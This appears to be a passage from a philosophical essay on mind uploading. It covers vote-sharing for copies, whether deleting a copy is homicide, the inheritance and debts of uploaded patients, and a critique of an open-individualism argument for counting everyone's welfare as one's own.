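The LessWrong post *Ideas wanted* raised this problem when it asked readers about democracy in a world of uploads. Bostrom and Shulman think that once anyone can mass-produce minds that support a cause, a democracy must either change "one person, one vote" or regulate the copying. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* suggests that people who copy themselves might have to share their vote with the copies. If there were a thousand of them, each would have a thousandth of a vote.

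One advantage of this rule is that nobody has to decide whether the copies are all him. It also doesn't imply that each copy matters less, whereas the formula in Hendrycks does imply this for identical copies. Bostrom and Shulman allow that two minds can have the same moral status but different political power.

The rule would become less fair over time. After twenty years, the copies may have different jobs, friends and opinions, and a thousandth of a vote each would be hard to defend. A copy's share could grow to a full vote over eighteen years, so that copying produced full votes no faster than having children does. Copying would still take far fewer resources, so the system would probably have to limit the number of copies too.

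Whether deleting a copy of a mind is homicide depends partly on what the copy is doing. Erasing a stored copy that has never been run seems different from erasing a mind that is awake and asking to go on. Bostrom and Shulman worry that someone could murder digital minds invisibly inside a computer. But they also think that moving a mind to another computer can count as survival, even if the move erases it from the first, so they can't treat every deletion as a killing.

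In the second case, the law may not need a theory of identity. If two copies of the man are running and one begs not to be deleted, somebody doesn't want to die, whether he is the original man or someone new. An earlier promise by the original to delete the spare should not count for much against that wish. But the law can't avoid the question of consciousness. If Searle is right, the copy isn't conscious, and its begging is no evidence that it is. Pausing and storing an unwanted copy would be a cheap precaution, although never restarting it could be as bad for the copy as deletion.

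If the law treats an uploaded patient as dead, his will takes effect and the upload owns nothing. If it treats him as alive, his children inherit nothing and his life insurer owes nothing. He could settle part of this beforehand by leaving his property to the upload. But if uploading cancelled his debts, his creditors would be harmed, and people might upload themselves to escape a loan. A court could transfer the man's property and debts to the upload without deciding whether he had survived. If there were several copies, the court could follow Bostrom and Shulman's suggestion that closely related digital minds might share rights and responsibilities, such as ownership of intellectual property.

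*Comment on "Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society"* criticizes Bostrom and Shulman's list for adapting the spirit of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to a world where the Declaration's basic categories may no longer fit. The worry is reasonable, since voting, homicide and inheritance all assume one person per body. A society could still replace the single category of "same person" with several rules. For example, it could hold an upload responsible for the patient's bank debts, as the same person, but also treat a doctor who uploads someone without consent as having committed homicide.

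### Eternalized expected utility

Some people would draw a much larger conclusion from uncertainty about identity. The argument for what its proponents call eternalized expected utility runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody ever experiences the end of their own experience. From the inside, nothing could tell Maria in advance whether death is permanent, whether she will be reborn, or whether one subject has everybody's experiences, a view known as open individualism.
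2. So she can't rationally give open individualism a negligible credence.
3. If it is true, other people's pain is pain she will feel.
4. So even if she cares only about herself, she should count everyone's welfare as possibly her own.

The argument is supposed to leave ordinary self-interest largely alone while making it irrational to exploit other people on a large scale.

The second step is the weakest. Experiences that both views predict can't favour either one, just as the replica's gladness can't, and they don't move the odds towards even. If Maria starts out thinking open individualism extremely unlikely, they give her no reason to change her mind. The problem arises even in a case more favourable to the argument. The philosopher Adam Elga imagined Al, who wakes up after someone has duplicated him and his surroundings in the night, and held that Al should think it as likely as not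 that he is the duplicate. *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario* replies that Al may reasonably assume this but doesn't have to. Al at least knows that there is a duplicate whose experience matches his own, whereas Maria has no comparable reason to think she might be everyone.

Proponents could say they need only a small credence. Suppose Maria's credence is one in a million. A stranger's headache then counts for almost nothing compared with her own, but a benefit to each of eight billion other people outweighs the same benefit to her by 8,000 to one. This fits the argument's intended conclusion, but only because an enormous population multiplies a credence that nobody has justified, just as a hundred years of uploaded life multiplied the credence of 3%.

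A reductionist can also reject both the view that everyone is one subject and the view that a sharp boundary separates each person from the rest. Proponents of the first view claim that if no subject persists, Maria has no principled reason to favour her own later experiences over a stranger's. On Parfit's Moderate Claim, she does have a reason, because she is psychologically continuous with the woman who will wake up in her bed tomorrow and not with the stranger.

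Even if the argument worked, the system could not use it to decide what to do for Maria. If she will have everyone's experiences, she will have them whether the hospital treats her, uploads her or lets her die.
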